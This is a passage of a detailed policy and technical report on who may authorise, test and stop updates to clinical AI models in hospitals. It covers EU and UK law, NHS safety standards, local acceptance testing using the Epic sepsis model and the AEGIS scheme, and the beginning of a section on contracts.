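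The FDA's decision-support guidance gives some vendors a reason to keep publishing much of what was on the card, so some of that information may remain available. A vendor that wants its tool to stay outside the device rules has to let clinicians review the basis for the tool's recommendations, and the FDA recommends that the vendor describe the tool's inputs, development, data and test results. These FDA recommendations do not include a date for each software revision, so the hospital may know how the vendor built the model but not when it last changed.

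## Who may authorise a change or order a stop in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Two laws govern changes to clinical AI models in the European Union (EU). *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, already binds manufacturers. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for *high-risk* AI systems, including a duty on hospitals to suspend a system that may be dangerous, but these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Great Britain has older device rules instead of these two laws. In England, the NHS also requires every organisation that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer.

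### Which duties bind today

The AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed them to August 2, 2028, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date applies to AI in products covered by the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, which include the Medical Device Regulation. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification.

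An AI device counts as high-risk only if it must be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks products under EU law. According to MDCG (2025), joint guidance from two groups in which every member state is represented, this requirement covers devices in class IIa and above, which include most AI devices. It excludes most class I devices and those a hospital makes for its own use. Emergency triage software can fall under both annexes. Under the guidance, the Annex I procedure takes precedence if the software is a medical device, which suggests that the 2028 date applies.

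The AI Act will apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after August 2, 2028. The MDCG guidance counted each unit separately, but under the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. A hospital could therefore buy an X-ray model in 2029 that has none of the Act's required safeguards, if the vendor sold the first copy in 2027 and has not changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. Many European hospitals are public bodies, but the Act leaves unclear whether they count as public authorities for this purpose.

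As of October 2026, the AI Act does not require any hospital to suspend a medical device or any vendor to supply a way of stopping one. The parts that already bind hospitals cover matters such as banned uses and staff training.

### Changes under the device regulation

A manufacturer must tell its notified body before it changes a certified device in a way that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Retraining will usually count as such a change. The notified body then either adds the change to the existing certificate or carries out a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a product meets the law.

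This rule is strictest for the highest-risk devices, because the notified body examines the technical file of each one. For classes IIa and IIb, it audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines a sample of files, with at least one for each group or category of device, as MDCG explains. A notified body can therefore certify a manufacturer's range without examining the technical file for its chest X-ray model. The notified body's control over a later update to that model depends largely on the manufacturer's change procedure and on what the contract between them requires the manufacturer to report.

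Some AI products still rely on certificates or declarations made under the rules that applied before 2021. Most of these products can stay on sale until the end of 2028, provided the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. Security patches and bug fixes usually don't count as significant changes, but a changed algorithm can. This gives vendors a good reason to postpone retraining, which keeps both unwanted and useful updates from hospitals.

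If a manufacturer has reason to believe that a device breaks the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall it. A national authority that finds an unacceptable risk can order the manufacturer to do so. If the manufacturer fails to act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the device. The hospital has no authority over any of these decisions, or over whether the notified body accepts an update.

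Hospitals have more responsibility for devices they make themselves. The regulation exempts these devices from the notified body's assessment if, among other conditions, the hospital reviews its experience with the device and takes all necessary corrective action. The chat assistant in Brussels, which its hospital notified as an in-house device, will probably stay outside the AI Act's high-risk duties even after 2028, but the hospital already has a legal duty to correct it.

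### The power to interrupt and the duty to correct

The AI Act calls the organisation responsible for a system its *provider*, which for a medical device means the manufacturer. Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The people a hospital assigns to oversee the system must be able to disregard or override an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

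The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out, so a documented way of closing the data feed might be enough. The measures must also be appropriate and proportionate, and for some models, ignoring the output is no substitute for stopping the model. A radiologist can ignore a box that an X-ray model draws around a suspected nodule. But if the model also sets the order in which scans are read, ignoring its score does not move up a patient it placed last, so the hospital needs a way to restore the usual order.

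MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system, which should not let anyone stop it during a critical part of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. Few models that read scans or charts raise this problem, but one could if it has replaced a manual check and nobody is ready to do that check.

Article 14 covers only interruption and gives the hospital no right to an earlier version. Rollback could fall under the European Commission's *Article 20*, which applies when a provider has reason to think that its system breaks the Act. The provider must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the hospitals that use it. Restoring the previous version is one way to bring the system into compliance, if that version complied. The provider chooses the measure, so it may disable the model even if a hospital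 would prefer the old version.

### The hospital's duty to suspend

Article 26 contains the main duty on hospitals. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists these obligations: using the system according to its instructions, assigning competent people to oversee it, monitoring it, and suspending it when there is a risk. The hospital must suspend use if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. It must also inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay.

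A hospital therefore does not have to wait for an injury or for proof. But the risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product of that kind, and every diagnostic model misses some patients. Suppose a vendor reports that its model detects 90% of cases, and a hospital checks 200 confirmed cases after an update and finds 30 misses instead of the expected 20. If the model still detected 90% of cases, fewer than one in 50 such checks would find 30 or more misses, so the hospital has grounds for concern. The vendor could reply that these patients were harder to diagnose, and the Act sets no numerical threshold that would settle the matter.

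Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a rollback, or what values are acceptable. They propose a scheme that judges a new version and the version already in use separately. They tested it on 11 successive versions of a sepsis model in a simulation using 20,336 patients' records. The scheme approved eight, approved one on condition of closer monitoring and sent one for clinical review. It rejected the last, whose sensitivity was 0.428, below the required 0.65.

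When the scheme rejected that version, it also raised an alarm about the model in use. A hospital in that position would have no safe version to install and reason to doubt the one running, so suspension would be the natural response. The simulation's limits were only illustrative, and real ones would need a clinical justification. But a hospital that fixed such limits before August 2028 would find it much easier to show when it had reason to suspend the model.

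### Substantial modification and planned changes

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's technical requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy, training data and human oversight, so an unplanned retraining could easily qualify.

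Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. This resembles the PCCP in the United States. The Article 43 exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale, but most clinical models stay fixed until the vendor retrains them and issues a new version. A vendor of a fixed model can still rely on the definition in Article 3, which excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment, but its position is less certain than that of a vendor whose model learns continuously.

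The device regulation has no matching exemption. MDCG thinks a planned change that the notified body has already assessed should not count as a change to the certified device either. This would let one plan satisfy both laws, but the guidance is not binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* notes that manufacturers still have to apply two separate tests to unplanned changes. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* says the two are likely to be hard to align.

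With the transitional rules included, a vendor may have to compare one update with four similar phrases.

| Test | Where it appears | What follows if the update meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Could affect safety, performance or conditions of use | Device regulation, rules on certified devices | The notified body has to consider the change |
| Significant change in design or intended purpose | Device regulation, rules on products with older certificates | The product needs certification under the current rules |
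| Substantial modification | AI Act, Articles 3 and 43 | The system needs a new conformity assessment |
| Significant change in design | AI Act, Article 111 | The Act starts to apply to a product already on the market |

Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's analysis, notes that the Omnibus does not explain which design changes meet the last test.

### A retrained chest X-ray model

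Suppose a vendor sells a class IIb model that marks suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The first hospital installs it in 2026, and in 2027 the vendor retrains it on 200,000 new images. Only the device regulation applies. The vendor assesses the effect on safety and performance, involves its notified body as the regulation and their contract require, and releases the new version. This process does not require the hospital's approval.

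If the vendor does the same in the autumn of 2028, it must also decide whether the retraining is a significant change in the model's design. If it is, the AI Act applies to the product for the first time. The vendor must then meet all the high-risk requirements, including the one on human oversight, and have the notified body assess compliance. The hospital must monitor the model and suspend it if a risk arises. Because an update the hospital did not request can give it this new legal duty, the hospital's contract should require the vendor to report how it has classified each update.

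A vendor that launches a new model in 2029 can avoid most of this work by describing in the original application how it will retrain the model, what data it will use and what performance each version must reach. Later versions that stay within that description need no new assessment. The hospital still has to check whether they suit its patients.

### A hospital that moves the threshold

If the hospital wants fewer false alarms from the same model, and the model's instructions allow thresholds between 0.20 and 0.40, it can raise the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 without anyone's permission. This is ordinary use, as it would be in the United States. The hospital does not become the provider under the AI Act or take on the manufacturer's obligations under the device regulation.

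If an analyst edits a configuration file to set the threshold at 0.60, the hospital has gone beyond the instructions. Under the device regulation, which already applies, anyone who modifies a device on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations. From August 2028, Article 25 of the AI Act will also make the hospital the provider if the change is a substantial modification. The hospital would then need its own technical documentation and conformity assessment.

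The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that system. Under the Omnibus, it would have to give the hospital the necessary documentation, describe known limitations and ways the model fails, and provide access for testing. A vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system *into* a high-risk one. That exception hardly fits an X-ray model that was high-risk from the start.

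The hospital might instead try to treat the altered model as an in-house device. It would have to show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs at an appropriate level of performance, which is difficult when the vendor's original is on sale. Asking the vendor to widen the permitted range is usually more sensible. Stopping the model altogether does not make the hospital its provider or manufacturer.

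Article 25 also covers companies that supply base models. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act does not expressly require a supplier to announce every change to the model behind an alias, so a device manufacturer should ask for this notice in the agreement.

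### The proposed revision of the device rules

Much of this could change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the device regulation that would also amend the AI Act. The text, which the doctors' association CPME (2026) reproduces, would move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, and their AI requirements come through the law on the product itself. Articles 14, 20, 25 and 26 would then no longer bind the makers and users of AI devices directly.

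The Omnibus moved only machinery out of Section A. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes the device revision, still to come in mid-2026, as the main place to settle how the two laws fit together. Until Parliament and the Council adopt it, AI devices stay in Section A and the 2028 date stands.

The Commission has to copy the AI Act's technical requirements and several provider duties, such as monitoring after sale, into the machinery rules. It does not have to copy the deployer's duty to suspend use. If the device revision followed the same pattern, manufacturers would probably still have to provide a means of stopping a model, but EU law might never require a hospital to use it.

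The Omnibus also gives the Commission a narrower power that does not depend on the revision. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the overlapping requirements. This power covers Articles 14, 20 and 25 but not Article 26, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the hospital's duty to suspend.

### Device rules in Great Britain

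The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supervises medical devices in the United Kingdom. The AI Act does not apply there, and Bird & Bird describe Great Britain's device rules as under review. Northern Ireland still applies the EU's device regulation.

Great Britain's current rules date from 2002 and derive from older EU law. Much of the software that the EU now places in class IIa or higher is still in class I under these rules. The manufacturer of a class I device declares its own compliance and registers the device with the MHRA, so no outside body reviews an update before release. For higher classes, an *approved body*, the British counterpart of a notified body, assesses substantial changes. The MHRA also accepts many devices based on their EU certification, so the EU rules on changes to those devices matter in British hospitals too.

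In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five shared principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind. A British manufacturer can use the principles to organise its updates and its discussions with an approved body, but they are not law, and following them does not give a plan the legal exemption that an authorised PCCP has in the United States.

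The MHRA can suspend the supply of a device or impose safety restrictions on it. It can also issue safety alerts that NHS organisations must act on. The vendor or the hospital then has to carry out the stop.

### The clinical safety officer and AI scribes

In England, two NHS safety standards for health software also apply. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the product, such as a hospital. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered and suitably experienced clinician trained in risk management. The hospital's officer oversees a *hazard log*, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and what the hospital does about each, and a *safety case*, the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

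Both standards cover updates. The hospital must apply its risk process to any modification before the modified system goes into use. For a retrained sepsis model, the safety officer might add the hazard that nurses receive too many alerts, require a check on local records, and advise against release until that check is complete. The standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device, so they also cover tools that device law may not, such as a discharge-date predictor.

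They give the hospital a process and a named person, but not control over the vendor's servers. If a vendor changes a prompt without notice, the safety officer will be responsible for a safety case that describes the previous version. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess the change, so an unannounced update released without that assessment breaches the manufacturer's duty before the hospital can carry out its own.

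This arrangement is harder to apply to AI scribes because their vendors can change them often. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance, organisations that adopt a scribe should complete the DCB0160 work and monitor the product in use. The guidance distinguishes tools that only transcribe speech from those that use generative AI to summarise a consultation, which are likely to be medical devices. An update that adds summaries to a transcription tool can therefore change its legal status, and the hospital should ask for evidence of MHRA registration before switching the feature on. For smaller updates, such as a new base model behind the same summary function, the hospital has to reassess the risks itself under DCB0160.

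### Whether a hospital must stop using a model

Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty on a hospital to stop using an AI device, but it is not yet in force for such devices. Some EU countries already have a broader rule. German law, for instance, prohibits operating a medical device when there is a reasonable suspicion that it endangers patients. England's care regulations do not mention AI, but they require hospitals to ensure that their equipment is safe, which in practice means taking unsafe equipment out of use.

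US federal device law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries, but it does not require them to suspend a model because they suspect a problem. The closest federal rule requires hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to keep equipment at an acceptable level of safety. A US hospital that notices its X-ray model missing more collapsed lungs, but knows of no injury, may therefore not have to report this under device law. From August 2028, an EU hospital whose model comes under the AI Act would have to suspend it if the misses suggested an unacceptable risk.

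## How a hospital tests and accepts an update

Regulators clear an update for patients in general, so each hospital has to check whether the new version works on its own patients. Hospitals have no standard way to do this. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI tools. The Duke University white paper draws on a workshop and calls with health systems, AI developers, policy experts and regulators.

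A thorough acceptance process has eight steps: notice from the vendor, triage by risk, a test on stored local cases, a silent run beside the old version, threshold setting, a limited release, full release and a log entry. The Epic Sepsis Model shows why several of these steps matter. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the first on 227,091 hospital encounters (visits or stays) at four American health systems.

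### Who owns a version change

Joyce and colleagues describe two teams for each AI tool. The *deployment team* puts the tool into use and includes a business owner, who knows the clinical work the tool affects, and a technology owner, who knows the tool. A vendor's product still needs a technology owner inside the hospital, and some health systems give this job to someone in IT. A separate *governance team* checks the deployment team's work, and ideally nobody sits on both. Above them, the hospital's AI committee sets the rules, including who manages version updates and who makes the final decision on safety.

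Hospitals often lack this kind of clear accountability for individual tools, according to Joyce and colleagues. It can also lapse when people leave. A vendor's notice may go unread if it is sent to a technology owner who has changed jobs, so the hospital has to reassign the role whenever staff move. Duke Health, Duke University's health system, names a clinical owner and a model owner for each AI tool.

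Hospitals can divide the work in different ways. One reasonable division, using these roles, would be:

| Step | Who decides | What would stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Technology owner | The vendor cannot say what has changed |
| Triage | Governance team | The update gives the tool a new use or legal status that nobody has reviewed |
| Test on stored cases | Governance team, on the analysts' results | More lost cases than the agreed limit, overall or in one group of patients |
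| Silent run | Technology owner | Missing inputs, late scores, or far more alerts than the stored cases predicted |
| Threshold setting | Business owner, with the staff who answer the alerts | No threshold catches enough cases at a workload the staff can manage |
| Limited release | Business owner | A safety event, or alerts that staff cannot answer |
| Full release | The person accountable for final safety decisions | An unsolved problem from the limited release |
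| Log entry | Technology owner | The version, date or settings are missing, so the release is incomplete |

A committee that meets once a month cannot decide on every prompt edit, so it has to delegate decisions about small changes in advance. The people listed in the table also need the authority to stop an update without waiting for the next meeting.

### Notice and triage

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect patient safety and to disclose when they add AI to an existing product. A useful notice lists the old and new versions, the layers that will change, the date of the update, and results for both versions on the same patients. If the hospital cannot delay the update, it has to complete the remaining steps within the notice period, and a week leaves time for little more than a test on stored cases.

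Triage determines which of the later steps an update has to go through. Bryan Health, an American health system, triages proposed AI tools before installing them. A workgroup decides whether a tool needs a full review by five subgroups, which cover clinical matters, IT and security, law and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each subgroup has its own 12 questions, for a total of 60 in a full review. Bryan Health is still defining how it will oversee tools after installation, but the same triage would suit updates.

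How much testing an update needs depends mainly on whether it can change the model's outputs and how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient. A patch to the login page needs only a quick check, while a retrained sepsis model needs every step, even if the vendor calls the release minor. If the update fixes a fault that is already hurting patients, the hospital may have to shorten the silent run or disable the model until the tests are complete.

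### The test on stored cases

Analysts run the old and new versions of the model on the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They count the gains, which are cases only the new version gets right, and the negative flips, which are cases only the old version gets right. They also check whether the negative flips fall mainly on one group of patients. The governance team should decide how much loss is acceptable before it sees the results, because a loss is easier to excuse once everyone expects the release.

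The records must contain only data that was available at the time of each prediction. If a blood result arrived at noon, the test cannot use it for a prediction made at ten. Recent cases are best because the mix of patients can change quickly, as it did in 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital paused version 1 of the Epic model. If the vendor tunes the new version on the hospital's own records, the analysts need cases that were not used for tuning, or the new version will look better than it is. Epic's version 2 allows such tuning, and all four health systems in the study did it before they switched.

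Analysts should also count the patients for whom the new version has no usable score. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored version 2's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because these early scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30.1% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The study left these patients out for both versions, so it cannot show which version would have served them better. A hospital with a slow laboratory would have to compare the versions for such patients using its own cases.

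### The silent run

In a *silent run*, the new version processes live data without showing its outputs to clinicians, who keep getting alerts from the old version. This can reveal faults that a test on stored records misses, such as a laboratory result that reaches the new version an hour late. It also shows how many alerts the new version would raise on an ordinary night shift.

The four health systems switched the alerts to version 2 and kept version 1 running silently, so their comparison came after the update had reached patients. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care. A hospital deciding whether to accept an update can keep its alerts working by running only the new version silently.

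Version 2 separated patients with and without sepsis better than version 1 at all four health systems, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 from its own tests at three sites, so the vendor's figures were a fair guide to overall accuracy.

The version that raises the alerts may have an advantage in such a comparison. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. This could have made version 2 look more accurate than it was, but the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the switch. In an ordinary silent run, the old version raises the alerts and so has any such advantage. A hospital should therefore be slow to reject a new version that scores slightly worse.

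### Setting the threshold

To compare the health systems, Wong and colleagues found, for each one, the score (from 0 to 100) at which version 2 caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases in the comparison | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| AUROC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
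| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

No default threshold could have given all four health systems the same sensitivity. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and at Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had more alerts than it needed to catch 60%. The thresholds differed this much even though each health system had tuned the model to its own patients, so a tuned model still needs a locally chosen threshold.

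The same sensitivity also meant very different workloads at different hospitals. Michigan would flag about 190 of every 1,000 encounters to find 25 with sepsis, while MetroHealth would flag about 50 to find 11. The business owner should set the threshold with the staff who answer the alerts, because they can judge whether they have time for that many checks. Silencing repeat alerts on the same patient for eight hours would considerably reduce the total, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

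Harris Health in Houston used Epic's recommended threshold for version 1, a score of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters from 2023 at its two emergency departments. The paper reports that the alert caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, based on 550 correct alerts. Elsewhere it gives 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis, so the percentage is uncertain, but even the larger number is only about a fifth of the 5,433 encounters with sepsis. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

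These figures use a different time window from the 60% in the four-system study, so they do not measure how much worse version 1 was. They still show the risk a hospital takes when it adopts a default before measuring what that default will catch.

### The cost of staying on version 1

Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using version 2 in August 2025, three years after its release, and more than 100 organisations still using version 1. At 60% sensitivity, staff in the four health systems would have had to check 7 to 14 flagged encounters to find one sepsis case with version 1, and 4 to 8 with version 2. An organisation still on version 1 may therefore be giving its nurses about twice as many alerts as version 2 would for the same number of detected cases.

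Simply installing version 2 could bring a smaller gain, because all four health systems tuned it first, and Wong and colleagues could not say how it performs without tuning. They also did not measure whether fewer patients died. Still, version 2 did better at every threshold and every site. Waiting a few months for testing would have forgone much less of that improvement, so a three-year delay is hard to defend as caution unless the hospital has tested the new version and found a problem.

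### Limited release, full release and the log

In a limited release, a few wards receive the new version's alerts while the others keep the old one. This tests how staff respond, which neither stored cases nor a silent run can show. The choice of wards affects the result. Version 2 of the Epic model did better in health systems where a larger share of sepsis began in the emergency department (71.5% at Emory, 38.9% at Michigan). A trial confined to the emergency department could therefore overstate how well the model will work on the wards, where sepsis is harder to predict.

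Before full release, the person accountable for safety should check that the hospital can still stop the new version and that staff know whom to call. The technology owner then records the version, the date and time it went live, the threshold and other settings, the test results, and who approved it.

Many health systems already keep an inventory of their AI tools that lists each tool's model version, owner and approval status, as Joyce and colleagues describe. An inventory that shows only the current version is not enough for investigating past harm. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports, and an AI reviewer joins the investigation of flagged events. That reviewer could use a dated log of updates to see quickly whether a cluster of reports followed an update.

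### How many cases a test needs

A careful process can still miss a harmful update if the hospital has too few patients with the disease. Suppose an update loses 4% of true sepsis cases, which the old version caught, and gains 2%, which the old version missed. Cases that both versions got right, or both got wrong, do not help to tell the versions apart. The standard test for paired results therefore uses only the losses and gains:

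z = (losses − gains) / √(losses + gains)

If the versions were equally good, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of tests. Analysts usually treat a value outside that range as evidence of a real difference.

With 1,000 sepsis cases, the hospital would expect 40 losses and 20 gains, so z = (40 − 20)/√60 = 2.6, which is enough to detect the harm. With 100 cases, it would expect 4 losses and 2 gains, so z = (4 − 2)/√6 = 0.8, which could easily be due to chance. The update is just as harmful at a small hospital, but 100 cases are too few to show it. Even with 1,000 cases, about one test in four would fall short of the 1.96 threshold, because the actual numbers vary around the expected ones.

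At the rates in the four-system study, Emory's six hospitals would collect 1,000 sepsis cases in about a month, Michigan in about three months, and Oregon and MetroHealth in about seven months each. A hospital with a tenth of MetroHealth's cases would need nearly six years. It could use six years of stored records instead, but many of those patients would have had different treatments and laboratory methods from those used now.

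A small hospital should not treat a z of 0.8 as a pass. With 4 losses and 2 gains among 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Afdideh and colleagues recommend a stricter rule for tests with fewer than about 500 cases. The tester sets the largest tolerable loss in advance and accepts the update only if the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

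This rule protects patients from harmful updates, but a small hospital that relies on its own data would also reject most harmless ones. Suppose the hospital would tolerate a loss of 3 percentage points and tests the new version on 100 cases. The new version gets three cases wrong that the old one got right, and three right that the old one got wrong. The interval then runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 5, and the update fails because the loss could exceed 3 points.

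### AEGIS: fixed rules for accepting a version

Afdideh and colleagues, at Sweden's Karolinska Institutet, designed AEGIS mainly for manufacturers, but a hospital could use the same kind of rules. AEGIS tests every new version on a *golden dataset*, a fixed group of patients (4,067 in the sepsis simulation) that the developers never use for training. It applies its rules in order of severity, and the first one that fits determines the decision.

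| Decision | Main rule in the sepsis simulation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Sensitivity below 0.65 | 0.428, after training on deliberately corrupted data |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version's | 0.702, compared with 0.723 for the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | 30% to 70% of 34 monitored inputs have shifted | 41% had shifted after patients from a second hospital joined the data |
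| Approval | None of the above | Retraining on more patients from the same hospital |

The team built the last five of the 11 versions to trigger particular outcomes. The simulation therefore shows that the rules can produce every decision, but not that they would sort real updates correctly. Under the rules, the ninth version should have gone to clinical review because its sensitivity of 0.697 was 0.026 below the first approved version's, but the paper lists it as approved.

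The tenth version's sensitivity rose to 0.824, but its specificity fell from 0.933 in the first version to 0.856. Among 1,000 patients without sepsis, false alarms would rise from 67 to 144. It was still approved under the rules because its specificity was far above 0.60. Some hospitals would accept the extra alarms in exchange for higher sensitivity, but others would not have enough staff to respond to them, so a hospital that borrows the scheme should add its own limit on alerts.

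A second experiment used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans, and relied on real differences between patients instead of corrupted data. The team first trained the model on scans taken after treatment, then added scans taken before surgery. The golden dataset had 200 patients, all scanned after treatment. The model's score on these patients, where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' outlines, rose to 0.742 and then fell to between 0.698 and 0.723 as the team added more scans from before surgery. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they did worse than the released version.

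Scores on the incoming scans taken before surgery reached 0.93, but the golden dataset had no such patients, so these gains could not count. Rejecting the update would be right for a clinic that follows treated patients but possibly wrong for one that plans operations. The experiment also compared single scores without confidence intervals, although 200 patients is well below the team's own limit of 500.

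Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2026. It describes AEGIS as support for decisions that manufacturers and regulators still have to make.

### Tests for models that write text

Sensitivity and specificity are poor measures of a discharge summary. Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for organisations that use outside suppliers' language models. The organisation first writes a *production contract*, a list of what the model must always or nearly always do. This is an internal document, not an agreement with the supplier. The organisation then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause and runs each prompt several times. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the limit for that group and sends the update for review if any group fails.

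A hospital's production contract for a summary tool might require that every allergy in the chart appear in the summary, every dose match the medication list, and the text arrive in the right field of the record. Each requirement has its own limit, so better writing cannot make up for a missing allergy.

Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on several Claude models, running 25 programming prompts three to five times each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but the models often broke the required format. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A hospital could have the same problem if its record software cannot read the format of a medically correct summary.

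In one case, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test and then failed one the next day. The team suspected a silent update, but a few runs cannot rule out random variation.

The trial was much too small to show that an update is safe, and its limits and prompts were also matters of judgement. Its 25 prompts were split into three groups of about eight. If a fault affects one case in ten, a test of eight different cases has a 43% chance of missing it. To be 95% confident that a model drops an allergy in fewer than 1% of summaries, a hospital would need to test about 300 different charts without a failure.

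A hospital can use an acceptance test to block an update only if the old version remains available. If the vendor's product calls the model through an alias, a name that can be redirected to a new version, the hospital may not discover the change until its next scheduled test fails. It can then ask the vendor to adjust the prompt, or have staff write the summaries themselves until the product passes again.

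### Shared testing

There is little evidence on how many hospitals test updates locally. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, but give no percentage. Most hospitals in the survey by Chang and colleagues named committees accountable for evaluation, but this does not show that anyone runs new versions on local cases. A hospital that tested a model at purchase may never have tested an update.

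Shared testing would help hospitals that have too few cases or too few analysts. Ten hospitals with 100 sepsis cases each could together detect the loss that none can detect alone. They would not have to exchange patient records, because each could run both versions on its own cases and report only the numbers of losses and gains. In the four-system study, each health system similarly analysed its own data, and the team combined the results without moving patient data between sites.

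A regional health authority or a professional body could organise such tests. The American College of Radiology already collects results from certain AI tools in a registry, reports back to each participating organisation and looks for wider trends. Joyce and colleagues note that the registry can reveal trends sooner than a single organisation could spot them. But its data come from tools already in use, so it is better suited to detecting a bad update after release than to deciding whether to accept one.

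The UK regulator, the MHRA, runs a controlled test environment called AI Airlock, which helps it and manufacturers examine new products. Seven manufacturers joined the second phase, according to the MHRA's *AI tools that could detect diseases earlier selected for next phase*. A hospital that had to approve an update within days would still need its own arrangements.

Hospitals taking part in a shared test may not be running the same model. If four health systems each tune Epic's version 2 locally, for example, they end up with four different sets of weights. The shared test could show whether tuned models generally do better than version 1, but each hospital would still have to test its own copy and choose its own threshold.

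Combined results can also hide harm at one site. If nine hospitals each gain one case and the tenth loses nine, the total is unchanged. The tenth hospital could detect its loss in its own 100 cases, because nine losses and no gains give a z of 3. Small hospitals should therefore keep testing locally for large losses, even if they rely on a shared test for smaller ones.

Hospitals may be reluctant to report poor results that a patient's lawyer could later use. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider legal protection for organisations that share safety information. Someone also has to pay for the analysts, and the vendor has to supply the new version early enough for the group to finish testing before the release date. The hospitals with the fewest cases would probably be the least able to take part without help from a larger neighbour or a public body.

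## What contracts and liability give the hospital and the vendor

Neither US nor EU law requires a vendor to get a hospital's consent before updating a clinical AI model, with or without a predetermined change control plan. A hospital that wants advance notice, time to test or a right to refuse therefore has to get it in the contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that the parties can divide tasks, information rights and liability between them, but cannot override the roles that the AI Act assigns. For example, if a hospital becomes a model's provider by substantially modifying it, a clause naming the vendor as provider will not change that.

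Signed hospital contracts are usually confidential. The public evidence consists mostly of model contracts, buyers' guides, suppliers' published terms and advice from law firms.

### Model contracts and buyers' guides

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Model Contract-Language for MedTech Cybersecurity* (2025) is the closest thing American hospitals have to a standard text. The council's members include hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies. Staff from GE Healthcare and Medtronic worked on the text alongside hospital staff, so a vendor would find it hard to dismiss the terms as unrealistic.

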